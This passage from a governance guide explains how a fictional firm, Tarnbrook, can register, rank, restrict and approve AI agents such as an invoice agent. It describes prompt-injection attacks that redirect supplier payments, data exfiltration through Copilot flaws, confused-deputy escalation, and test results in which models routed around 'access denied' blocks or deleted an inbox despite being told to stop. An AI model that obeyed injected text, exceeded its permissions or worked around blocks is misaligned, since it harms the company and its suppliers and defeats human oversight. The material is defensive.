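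Purchasing records don't show free tools or features that a vendor adds to an existing contract, so Tarnbrook should also ask each software supplier which of its features act on company data and which are on by default. Network traffic can reveal connections from company machines to AI providers and unknown MCP connectors. In a Salt Labs survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals, described in ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, 33% had found an unauthorised or misconfigured connector in the past year. Traffic records reveal little about agents on a vendor's servers, because those agents' calls to the model never cross the company's network.

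Staff declarations can fill some of these gaps if people don't expect to be punished for what they declare. "Which of your tasks now run without you?" is a better question than "Do you use AI agents?", because few people would describe a feature of their email program as an agent.

Software can do part of the search. According to Help Net Security's *Dataiku Agent Management reveals unmonitored AI agents* (2026), most agent platforms show only the agents built on them, and Dataiku's product connects to several platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce, to list their agents in one inventory. If the product has to connect to a platform to see the agents there, it will probably miss agents on platforms nobody mentioned, although Dataiku promises that it finds every agent.

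Even a thorough search can be out of date the next morning, because a vendor's update can add an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, issued by six agencies, recommends regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. An unlisted agent then stops working, and whoever relied on it comes forward. Tarnbrook should give a few weeks' warning before it starts blocking, because the unlisted agent may be the one that prepares the month-end accounts. Blocking also won't stop an agent that uses an employee's login, because the system identifies it as the employee.

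### How many organisations have a register

Roughly one organisation in five seems to keep a list of its AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals for Strata Identity and found that 21% kept a register of active agents. IBM's *AI in Motion* (2026) reports that 18% have a complete inventory of their AI systems, including those that are not agents. Strata and IBM both sell software for managing AI or access to it, so they have a reason to publicise low figures.

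Many organisations are more confident that they know their agents than their experience supports. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, 47% of security chiefs felt able to identify all their agents. A second Cloud Security Alliance survey drew 418 responses and was commissioned by Token Security, which sells security software for agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026), 68% of respondents claimed strong visibility of their agents, yet 82% had discovered a previously unknown one in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. A discovery isn't necessarily a bad sign, because an organisation that never finds an unknown agent may not be looking.

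Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which AvePoint commissioned, found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. The survey covered 750 enterprise leaders, according to SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says*.

### What one entry contains

The entry for Tarnbrook's invoice agent could look like this.

| Field | Invoice agent |
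|---|---|
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders, update supplier records, prepare payments. Not for choosing or ranking suppliers |
| Business owner | Head of accounts payable, by name, with a named deputy |
| Technical owner | Finance systems manager, by name, with a named deputy |
| Vendor and model | The software firm, its product version, and the AI model version it last confirmed in writing |
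| Connected systems | Accounts inbox; accounting system, including supplier records and purchase orders |
| Can read | Emails and attachments in the accounts inbox, supplier records, purchase orders |
| Can change | Supplier records, including addresses and bank accounts; draft payments. Cannot release payments |
| Users | Accounts clerks |
| Risk tier | High, because it can change bank accounts |
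| Last run | 4 December 2026 |
| Last review | 16 November 2026; next due in February 2027 |

The purpose field should list excluded uses as well as intended ones, because a new use can change the agent's legal classification. Write permissions need the most detail. If an entry contained only "updates supplier records", a reviewer might think of invoice dates and phone numbers and easily miss that the agent can redirect payments.

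### Ranking agents by risk

IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact (how bad the harm would be). It lists five factors for each but gives no formula for combining them.

Impact depends on how much error the work tolerates, whether the agent can access sensitive data or external systems, what it can change, and how easily someone can reverse its actions. Persistent memory makes access to sensitive data riskier, since the agent can carry that data from one session to the next. An action may be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, such as a contract.

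The likelihood of harm rises when an agent decides its own steps instead of following a set procedure, and when the task is complex. IMDA contrasts the simple task of picking out action points from a meeting transcript with the complex one of applying a nuanced policy on data sharing. Likelihood also rises when the agent is exposed to external systems, when an outside party runs it and the deployer sees less of its workings, and when several agents interact. Access to external systems is on both lists because the agent may leak data and outsiders may feed it instructions.

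These factors concern what an agent can do, which may be much more than its job requires. Baum recommends recording an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could cause with all its access, separately from the risk of its intended behaviour. The six agencies give an example of excessive access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the user who asked.

Tarnbrook could turn all this into three tiers by ranking each action that an agent can take:

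- **Low:** a mistake does little harm, and anyone can correct it at any time.
- **Medium:** a mistake exposes sensitive data or disrupts work, but someone can put it right with some effort or within a certain time.
- **High:** a mistake could cause serious loss to the company or a person, and may be impossible to undo by the time anyone notices.

It then moves the action up a tier if at least two of these conditions are true: the agent chooses its own steps, the task is complex, or the agent reads content written by outsiders. The agent takes the tier of its riskiest action.

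| Agent | Impact | Likelihood | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser, which reads transcripts of its user's ordinary internal meetings and saves a summary | Users can correct a bad summary | No to all three | Low |
| Invoice agent | A changed bank account may send money to a criminal before anyone notices | Reads outsiders' emails, but follows a fixed sequence of simple steps | High |
| Agent that deletes customer records when their retention period ends | Deleted records may be gone for good | No to all three | High |

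Small changes would alter these results. A summariser for disciplinary meetings would be in the medium tier because it would handle personal data. The invoice agent would drop to medium if Tarnbrook removed its power to change bank accounts. The deletion agent might drop too if the company could restore deleted records for 30 days, provided someone would notice a wrong deletion within that time.

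The deletion agent belongs in the top tier even if it follows simple rules and hardly ever fails. Likelihood is harder to estimate than severity, and a small chance of error per action adds up. If the invoice agent made one error in 10,000 payments, at 400 payments a day it would prepare a wrong one about every 25 working days. It is therefore safer to let likelihood raise a tier but never lower it. Human approval shouldn't lower a tier either, because Tarnbrook uses the tier to decide whether an action needs approval.

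Another objection is that nearly every useful agent can do at least one dangerous thing, so most will end up in the high tier. That matters less if controls on the whole agent, such as how often someone reviews it, depend on its overall tier, and controls on each action depend on that action's own tier. A clerk then does not have to approve every invoice date that a high-tier agent records.

Dayos, an automation company among IMDA's case studies, ranks actions in a similar way. It scored each type of IT support ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer. This tier includes password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For the middle 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't touch the top 10%, which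 includes security changes. Dayos sells the platform it describes, so its account is likely to be favourable. Its question about review is still worth copying, because an agent probably shouldn't be able to take dangerous actions that people can't realistically review.

### Who does what

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an organisation has to assign human oversight to particular people, train them and give them clear tasks. They divide oversight into three kinds: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system behaves over many tasks, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Adding a business owner and a technical owner gives Tarnbrook five roles to fill.

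| Role | At Tarnbrook | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Head of accounts payable | Decides what the agent is for, accepts the remaining risk, and can end its use |
| Technical owner | Finance systems manager | Manages settings, credentials and updates, and can switch the agent off |
| Approver of single actions | Accounts clerk | Accepts or rejects a particular change, such as a new bank account |
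| Monitor of overall behaviour | Financial controller | Looks for patterns over weeks, such as a rise in changed bank accounts |
| Compliance reviewer | Internal auditor | Checks that the legal duties are met and that the other four do their jobs |

Some of these people can look after many agents, but the approver has to understand the work. A clerk who knows the suppliers may find it odd that one of them has a new bank account in another country, while an IT specialist would see only a valid account number.

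The roles protect the company only if different people hold them. If the clerk who approves bank account changes also monitors the overall pattern, she is checking her own decisions and is unlikely to notice that she has started approving everything. A dishonest clerk could approve a fraudulent change and then explain away the trace. A technical owner who also approves actions can remove the approval step whenever it gets in the way. A head of accounts payable who has promised savings from the agent is a poor judge of whether to suspend it. If a company has too few people for five roles, the most important separation is between the person who approves actions and the person who checks those approvals afterwards.

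In another of IMDA's cases, PwC Singapore uses an agent to draft sections of internal reports. The team that builds the application also monitors it, a separate risk team advises on controls, and the staff who use the drafts review them. That seems reasonable for drafts that a professional rewrites before anyone relies on them. It would be weaker for payments, where the builders might be slow to report their own mistakes.

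Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible, if each person assumes that another is watching, so the business owner should answer for the agent as a whole. *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), from Gravitee, which sells agent management software, reports a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain. Fewer than one in ten organisations had a named person formally accountable for what their agents do. Among respondents, 97% ran agents that call other agents, but only 27% had defined who is accountable across such a chain.

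### When an owner leaves

If an agent runs under a departing employee's account, closing the account may stop the agent halfway through its work. If IT leaves the account open to avoid that, the agent keeps running with a former employee's access. Agents with their own credentials can stay in use through several changes of owner without anyone reviewing them.

Arrakis Security, which sells protection for agents, examined thousands of them in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026), about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days, yet they still had access. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsecured web address. Some may run only every three months, so inactivity doesn't prove that nobody needs them. Tarnbrook can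 use the register's "last run" field to see which owners to ask.

As part of its leaving procedure, Tarnbrook can search the register for the employee's agents and require a new owner for each on the employee's last day. If no one takes an agent on within two weeks, the technical owner suspends it. Retiring an agent means switching it off, revoking its keys and permissions, and keeping its closed register entry for later audits. In its Token Security survey, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

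### Changes that call for a new assessment

IMDA suggests deciding in advance which changes trigger a review. Its examples include new model versions, modified tools, a shift in the business context, worsening performance and new legal requirements.

A new tool can change an agent's risk tier immediately. If the software firm adds a function that releases payments, Tarnbrook's agent could complete a fraud that currently needs a person's help.

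A new model version can change decisions even if nobody touches the settings. Baum describes a system that acts only above a certain confidence level. If the new model's confidence is slightly higher than the old one's in the same case, the system may make a decision that it would previously have left to a person. Tarnbrook should rerun a set of past invoices after each update and compare the results.

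**A new user group** may have different rights and less knowledge. In the six agencies' example, an agent that installs software patches has broad rights to change files. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Before Tarnbrook opens the invoice agent to warehouse managers, it needs to know whether they could use the agent to make changes they couldn't make themselves.

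An agent also needs a new review when it starts reading a new source of outside content or when other agents start to rely on its output.

IMDA proposes scaling the review to the change, with a light review for refinements to an agent's instructions, a full one for model updates or greater autonomy, and an immediate reassessment when a critical change affects high-stakes decisions. It is easy to mistake a change that needs a full review for a refinement. For example, adding the sentence "If the system rejects a payment, try a smaller amount" to the instructions could leave suppliers partly paid. Tarnbrook should base the depth of the review on what the agent can now do differently, however small the edit.

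The company often learns of a vendor's changes only if the contract requires notice. Regular reviews catch some of the changes that vendors don't report. Tarnbrook reviews high-tier agents every three months, medium-tier every six months and low-tier once a year. At each review, the technical owner compares the rights in the register with those in the connected systems, and any difference triggers a new assessment.

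## Limiting what each agent can reach and do

Now that the register records what the invoice agent can read and change, Tarnbrook has to decide how much of that access the agent should keep, and get the connected systems to enforce the decision. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Companies often give staff more access than they need without much harm, because an employee who can open the payroll folder usually has no reason to. With an agent, anyone who can put text in front of it can try to persuade it to open the folder.

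### Whose access the agent uses

An agent can reach a connected system in three ways, and the choice affects both security and traceability.

| Arrangement | What limits the agent | Whose name the system's log shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account, which several programs use with one key | The account's rights, usually everything that any of the programs needs | The account's | One stolen key exposes everything, and nobody can tell which agent acted |
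| Delegated access | The rights of the user who made the request, or a narrower set that she approved | The user's, and in better systems the agent's too | The agent may reach everything the user can reach, whether the task needs it or not |
| Agent identity | Rights that the company sets for that agent | The agent's | People with few rights may get the agent to use its own |

The shared account is the weakest of these. The Australian Signals Directorate's six-agency guidance warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged for long periods, share between agents or protect poorly. Suppose five of Tarnbrook's finance agents share an account. If one needs payroll data, the other four, including the invoice agent, can read it too. If the key leaks, changing it interrupts all five agents, which tempts people to delay the change.

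Delegated access suits an assistant that answers one person's requests, but what the assistant can do then depends on that person's rights. If the head of accounts payable can release payments and starts the invoice agent under her own rights, the agent may be able to release them too. Delegated access is also awkward for jobs that run at night, when no user is present.

The six agencies want developers to give each agent its own identity with its own keys or certificates. This fits the invoice agent, whose job is the same whoever starts it. Tarnbrook should still record which clerk started each run, and the connector should allow an action only if both the agent and that clerk are allowed to take it. Otherwise a warehouse manager who can't edit supplier records could get the agent to edit them for him.

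### How OAuth and MCP grant access

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets an application act on an account without learning the password. The user logs in with an authorisation server, often the company's own login service, and approves a list of named permissions, called scopes, such as "read invoices". The application receives an access token that carries those scopes and normally expires.

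The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects many agents to company systems, builds on OAuth. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current version of the rules, a clerk who connects an agent to the accounting system goes through roughly these steps:

1. The agent's client sends the connector a request without a token. The connector refuses it and should name the scopes it needs.
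2. The client finds the authorisation server and opens a browser page, where the clerk logs in and approves the scopes.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for that connector.
4. The client attaches the token to every request, and the connector checks that the token is valid and meant for it.
5. If the agent tries something the token doesn't cover, such as editing a supplier record, the connector should refuse and name the missing scope. The client can then seek a broader token, a process called step-up authorisation.

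An agent that works under its own identity may have no clerk to ask at the fifth step. In that case, the specification lets the client give up at once. Tarnbrook should prefer this setting so that the technical owner can look into the refusal before the agent gets more access.

A connector must reject tokens issued for any other service and must not pass them on. The login vendor WorkOS says that naming the intended connector in each token request prevents a malicious connector from obtaining tokens meant for another. Otherwise, a connector that looks up exchange rates might collect a token that also gives access to the accounting system.

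Several gaps remain, and deployers should ask their vendors about each. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a connector can conform to the standard without checking anyone's rights. Connectors that communicate directly with a program on the same machine don't follow the authorisation rules and take their credentials from the machine's settings. If a connector doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client requests every scope the connector publishes. In a step-up request, the client requests its earlier scopes along with the new one, so an agent that needed write access once may keep requesting it.

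The connector's developer decides how precise its scopes are. A single scope for editing suppliers may cover both phone numbers and bank accounts. But the specification lets a connector decide which scopes to require based on the content of a request, so the invoice agent's software firm could require a separate scope for bank accounts or for payments above a certain amount.

A precise scope also controls only the connection between the agent and the connector. Since the connector can't pass on the agent's token, it needs another credential for the accounting system. If that credential belongs to a powerful shared account, Tarnbrook relies entirely on the connector's code to keep the agent within its limits.

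### How an agent becomes a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program with many rights that is tricked into using them by someone with fewer. The six agencies use the procurement agent described earlier as an example. The right-hand column lists what might have interrupted each step.

| Step in the agencies' example | What could have interrupted it |
|---|---|
| To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts | Separate, narrow rights for each task, with contracts read-only |
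| It evaluates the permissions only when it first deploys the agent | Expiry dates, and a check at every call |
| Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent and trust what it does | Checks on requests from other agents, as for requests from people |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the workflow and inherits the agent's access | A separate credential for each tool |
| With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do | A check of the requester's rights as well as the agent's |
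| The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection | Log entries that also name the requester and the tool |

Each system works as designed. The finance system confirms that the procurement agent may approve payments, but no system checks who originally requested the payment.

Checking permissions once isn't enough either. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent uses an outside firm's scheduling component, which the organisation gave broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on stored authorisation decisions and can use sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. At Tarnbrook, an agent that checked a clerk's rights only in the morning could keep using them all afternoon, even if the company withdrew them at noon.

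Checking the requester's rights doesn't stop every attack. If a hostile email causes the invoice agent to try to change a supplier's bank account, the check passes because the clerk who started the run is allowed to edit suppliers. But the instruction came from the email's author, who has no rights at Tarnbrook and never logs in.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

The leading models now resist prompt injection far better than those of a year ago, but none is immune. The security firm Gray Swan runs a widely used test in which hidden instructions are meant to redirect an agent. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results from the test. They give these chances that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

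| Model | In Anthropic's results | In OpenAI's results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two different scores, so the two companies evidently didn't run identical tests. The table therefore doesn't prove that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra. Anthropic published its figures in July 2026 and OpenAI in September, and newer models may do better.

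A single attempt to attack Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of success. If the same were true of hostile emails to Tarnbrook's agent, one in 500 would succeed on average. Sending 500 emails costs almost nothing, and the agent handles 400 invoices on an ordinary day. The real chance could be lower, because the test uses selected attacks, or higher, because a criminal can tailor an email to Tarnbrook's suppliers and keep adjusting it.

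Results also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt even with safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 has since done much better in browsers, with no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. The article adds that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

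Attackers who choose their own methods have had more success than these figures suggest. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public Gray Swan competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models while also trying to keep the user from noticing. Every model was successfully attacked at least once. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around office work such as analysing a bond portfolio, found successful attacks on the leading models of every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an incentive to find them.

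TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that none of these percentages is the probability of a real breach. They are most useful for choosing between products and for showing that some attacks succeed. A deployer should therefore plan for a successful attack, and the consequences will depend on what the agent can do.

### Limits outside the model and instructions inside it

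Tarnbrook could write "never release a payment" in the agent's standing instructions, or it could give the agent's account no right to release payments. The model receives the instruction as text, and a hostile email can contradict it. The permission check is ordinary code in the accounting system that doesn't process the email, so the email can't affect its result.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a written policy on when to stop and ask the user reduced unauthorised transactions but did not eliminate them. The tests placed models in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions designed to provoke mistakes. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. It made no real difference to Astra's data leaks, which occurred at a rate of 4.3%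 without the policy and 4.5% with it. Failures should be far rarer in ordinary work. Still, instructions only make a forbidden action less likely, whereas withholding the permission prevents it unless the system has a flaw or the agent can reach the same result another way.

The six agencies recommend constraints that agents cannot override, approved lists of tools and tool versions, and a ban on agents changing their own rights. A company can also leave a tool out or narrow the inputs it accepts. For example, an agent cannot change a supplier's bank account through an update tool that has no field for it. Caps on money or on the number of actions limit the total damage when each action looks normal.

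An agent that is blocked may look for a way around the block. In another OpenAI test, models ran into barriers such as "access denied" errors while working on tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to complete the task by other means in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these cases were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the surrounding safeguards, some of which would probably have stopped the workarounds. Tarnbrook should still look for every route an agent could take to a blocked outcome. For example, an agent that can't edit a supplier's bank details but can write notes on a payment could add "supplier has moved to the account below", and a busy clerk might act on it.

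#### Where only a model can check

Permissions limit which actions an agent can take, but they don't check whether the content of an action is accurate or appropriate. The accounting system can check whether an agent may propose a new address for a supplier, but not whether the supplier has moved. It also can't check whether a polite reply to a supplier reveals another customer's prices, or whether an invoice for "consulting" describes work that anyone did. These checks need a person or, where there are too many cases for people to review, another model.

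The agencies recommend filters that look for injected instructions, and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out. These are worth having, but an email written to fool the first agent may also fool them. It probably helps to show the second agent only the proposed action and the company's own records, not the email. Simple rules should first do whatever checks they can, such as comparing the country of a new bank account with the supplier's country.

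### Private data, outside text and a way to send data out

Some access rights are harmless until an agent also has certain others. Tarnbrook's invoice agent reads emails from outsiders and can see suppliers' bank details. If it has no way to send anything out, a hostile email might make it spoil some records but can't make it leak them. An agent that emails monthly statements to suppliers and reads only accounting records can send data out, but outsiders can't write anything it reads.

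Now suppose Tarnbrook merges the two into one agent that can answer suppliers who ask when they will be paid. An outsider could write to the accounts inbox with a hidden request for other suppliers' bank details, and the agent might include them in its reply. Each right may have passed its own review, so a review has to look at an agent's rights together. Software developer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and applies the phrase to the Copilot flaw described below (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025).

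Data can also leave the company through channels other than email. A web request can carry data in its address, and so can a link or an image in a message that the agent shows a clerk. A bank transfer has a reference field that the recipient can read.

#### Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a user's emails, files and chats. In 2025 the security firm Aim disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak, which let an outsider steal data by sending a single email, without the user clicking anything.

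The attack depended on access that Copilot had by design. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Copilot could read emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents. It drew on email from strangers alongside confidential files, and its answers could load content from outside the company. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how the attackers' email got past Copilot's filter for injected instructions. They recommend least privilege and access rules based on where content comes from. Such a rule could prevent an agent that has opened an outsider's email from sending anything out until the task ends. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw, that customers did not need to take any action, and that there was no evidence of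 criminal use.

A similar case followed in June 2026, when the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that attackers could exploit with a single click by a user on a genuine Microsoft link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the attack could reach whatever the signed-in user could, including calendar entries, indexed files and security codes in the inbox. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. It patched another Copilot flaw that exposed data in August, according to the OECD AI incident database entry *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

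Customers couldn't have prevented these flaws, which were in Microsoft's product, but they did control how much each employee, and so each employee's Copilot, could reach. An attacker who used the flaws against a clerk could take whatever that clerk had access to, whether that was one accounts folder or every shared drive.

#### Splitting the work between two agents

Separating the dangerous rights is usually the best remedy. The six agencies suggest roles with clear boundaries, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At Tarnbrook, a reading agent with access only to supplier emails could return a fixed form containing the supplier number, invoice number, date and amount. A second program would check the form and prepare the payment without seeing the email.

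The split works well for dates and numbers, which leave little room for hidden instructions, but a free-text field would let them through. The split does not protect against false data. A forged bank account number is a valid entry for a bank account field, so the second program would pass it along. Someone has to confirm the account with the supplier, using a phone number that Tarnbrook already had.

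### The invoice agent's permissions, line by line

Tarnbrook's technical owner could set the agent's rights like this.

| Item | The agent may | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts inbox | Read messages and attachments | This inbox only, with no sending, forwarding or deleting |
| Purchase orders | Read | Open orders only |
| Supplier records | Read | Suppliers with an open order or an unpaid invoice |
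| Invoice number and date on a supplier's record | Write | 500 updates a day |
| Supplier's address or bank account | Propose a new value | The old value stays until a clerk accepts the new one |
| Draft payments | Create | One per invoice, at most €10,000 each; 500 drafts and €630,000 a day in total |
| Releasing payments, creating suppliers, deleting records | Never | No right in the accounting system, and no tool |
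| The web, other mailboxes, its own permissions | Never | No right, and no tool |

The agent works under its own identity, with tokens that expire after an hour. All its rights end on 28 February 2027 unless the head of accounts payable renews them at that month's review. If everyone forgets the review, the agent stops. That is inconvenient, but people will notice, which they would not if its access continued by default.

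The daily caps are 25% above normal. The agent prepares 400 drafts on an ordinary day, so the cap is 500. If the €1,260 invoice from the earlier example is typical, 400 drafts total €504,000, so the cap on their total value is €630,000. The agent usually makes 2,400 tool calls a day, so the cap on those would be 3,000. The 25% margin is a guess, and Tarnbrook should adjust it after a few month-ends. When the agent reaches a cap, it should pause and alert the technical owner, since a busy day is a more likely cause than fraud.

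Caps mainly stop runaway loops and floods of activity, such as a software error that creates thousands of drafts overnight. They do little against a criminal who sends one forged invoice for €9,000. The bank account line does more against fraud, because a forged email now produces only a proposal. When and how the clerk should check that proposal falls under human approval. The agent stays in the high tier, because approval never lowers a tier.

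The limit of one draft per invoice also guards against the retry with a smaller amount described in the first section, but only if a rejected draft counts toward the limit. The retry then fails and a clerk looks at the mismatch.

Some accounting systems can't set rights for individual fields. If Tarnbrook's can't, the software firm could split the update tool in two, one that updates invoice numbers and dates and one that only files proposals. The connector would then enforce the limit, which is weaker than a limit in the accounting system but much stronger than an instruction.

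Tarnbrook should test the limits without the model. If the technical owner asks the agent to release a payment and it declines, the model might still attempt the payment another time. She should use the agent's own credential to connect to a test copy of the accounting system and try each forbidden action directly. The accounting system itself should reject every one.

### What administrators can restrict in office products

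Most of Tarnbrook's agents come with products it can't redesign, so it depends on the settings vendors provide. Their names and details change often, but the useful ones fall into a few types.

Administrators can control which outside applications connect to company accounts. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, lets them stop employees from approving outside applications and send those requests to an administrator instead. Google Workspace lets them block an application or deny it access to services they have marked as restricted.

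Enterprise-Managed Authorization, a newer MCP mechanism released in June 2026, lets a company's login service grant access to approved connectors, so employees no longer have to approve each one themselves (Raj, 2026, *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*, a developer's guide). The IT department can grant access from one place, but a mistake there affects everyone at once. The IT firm Sage IT notes that these controls only authenticate the connection and set its scope, so the company still has to apply least privilege itself.

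For assistants that use delegated access, the most effective setting to change is often users' own permissions. The Next Web's report on SearchLeak concludes that tightening access so that Copilot indexes less content would limit what any future flaw could reach. SharePoint administrators can also exclude particular sites from Copilot's search. Old sharing links are a good place to start, because an assistant can quickly search a folder that someone opened to all staff years ago and that employees were unlikely to find on their own.

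Some products, such as the Claude apps, also have settings for individual actions. Administrators should find out who can change them. If each clerk can switch "needs approval" to "always allowed", the setting is convenient for her but doesn't protect the company.

If a product offers only all-or-nothing access to a mailbox or database, Tarnbrook can sometimes limit what the agent can reach, for example by creating a separate inbox for invoices or giving the agent a copy of the supplier list without bank details. If neither is possible, the company has to decide whether the agent is useful enough to justify access it doesn't need, and the business owner should record that decision in the register.

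## Deciding which actions need human approval, and checking that it works

Tarnbrook's invoice agent can propose a new bank account for a supplier, but the old account stays in place until a clerk accepts the change. This is an approval checkpoint, a point where an agent must wait for a person to accept or reject an action. Every checkpoint takes attention, and people who get too many requests stop reading them. Tarnbrook therefore has to choose which actions are worth a clerk's time, and then check whether the clerks catch the bad ones.

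### Where the agent has to wait

IMDA gives four grounds for a checkpoint:

- The stakes are high, as when an agent edits sensitive data, makes a final decision in a field such as health care or law, or does something that could make the organisation liable.
- The action is hard to reverse, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment.
- The agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database that has nothing to do with its task, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
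- The user has set a limit, such as a purchase amount above which the agent must ask.

Applied literally, the second ground would require approval for every email an office agent sends. A company still has to distinguish routine messages, such as meeting reminders, from consequential ones, such as price offers, and the risk tiers in the register are a reasonable place to start.

The Australian Signals Directorate's six-agency guidance adds that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, must decide when it needs approval. An agent misled by a hostile email will also misjudge whether its next action needs checking. Telling the agent to ask for approval isn't enough either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began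 deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Like the agent's other limits, the approval step has to be built into the connector or the connected system. The agent may ask for approval more often than the rules require, but it must never skip one that they require.

IMDA treats users' limits the same way, as an addition to the organisation's own. A Tarnbrook clerk in a dispute with a supplier could make all payments to that supplier wait, but she couldn't switch off the check on bank accounts.

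IMDA also recommends refusing by default when no approver is available, or when an agent tries a new kind of action that no rule covers. A request must therefore never be approved automatically because nobody answered it within an hour. At Tarnbrook, an unanswered request stays in the queue while the agent moves on to the next invoice, and a second clerk takes over if the first is away.

### The invoice agent's 35 requests a day

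Tarnbrook applies these grounds to the agent's 2,400 daily tool calls as follows.

| Action | Calls a day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading emails, invoices, supplier records and purchase orders | 1,600 | Proceeds |
| Recording an invoice number and date | 395 | Proceeds |
| Proposing new bank details for a supplier | 5 | Waits for a clerk |
| Drafting a payment that takes a supplier above €5,000 for the day | 30 | Waits for a clerk |
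| Drafting any other payment | 370 | Goes into the payment run |

Address changes also wait for approval, but they come up only a few times a month, so on most days 35 of the agent's 800 changes need a decision. Someone in finance still has to release the payment run for the other 370 payments, but the list is too long for them to examine each item.

The €5,000 limit picks out a small share of payments that make up a large share of the money. If the 30 large payments average €6,000, they total €180,000 of the €504,000 the agent prepares each day. Tarnbrook applies the limit to each supplier's daily total because someone could otherwise avoid it by splitting a €9,000 invoice in two.

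Every change to a supplier's bank details waits for human approval, even if the supplier is owed only €50. A criminal who sends a forged invoice in a real supplier's name gains nothing if the money goes to that supplier's account. But once he gets the bank details changed to his own, he can collect payments on the supplier's genuine invoices, all of them below the limit for approval.

Unusual behaviour occasionally triggers an extra approval request. For example, Tarnbrook might hold a payment if the invoice is more than three times the supplier's usual amount, or if it matches another invoice from the same week.

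### A poor request and a good one

Suppose an email asks Tarnbrook to pay supplier 1182 into a new account. Many products would show the clerk something like this:

> Invoice agent wants to use update_supplier (ID 1182). Allow? Yes / No / Always allow

She can't tell whether the agent is correcting a phone number or redirecting money. "Always allow" would also remove the checkpoint for every later change. A better request for the same action could contain these lines:

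| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Supplier 1182: replace the Belgian account ending 4471 with a Lithuanian account ending 9026 |
| History | 31 payments to the old account since 2022, none to the new one |
| Origin | Email received at 08:14 from an address that has never written to Tarnbrook before (link to the email) |
| Effect | Today's payment run would send €3,780 for three invoices to the new account |
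| Company rule | "Change bank details only after calling the supplier on a number already on file." No call recorded |
| Choices | Reject / Hold and call the supplier / Accept, with the name of the person who confirmed and the time of the call |

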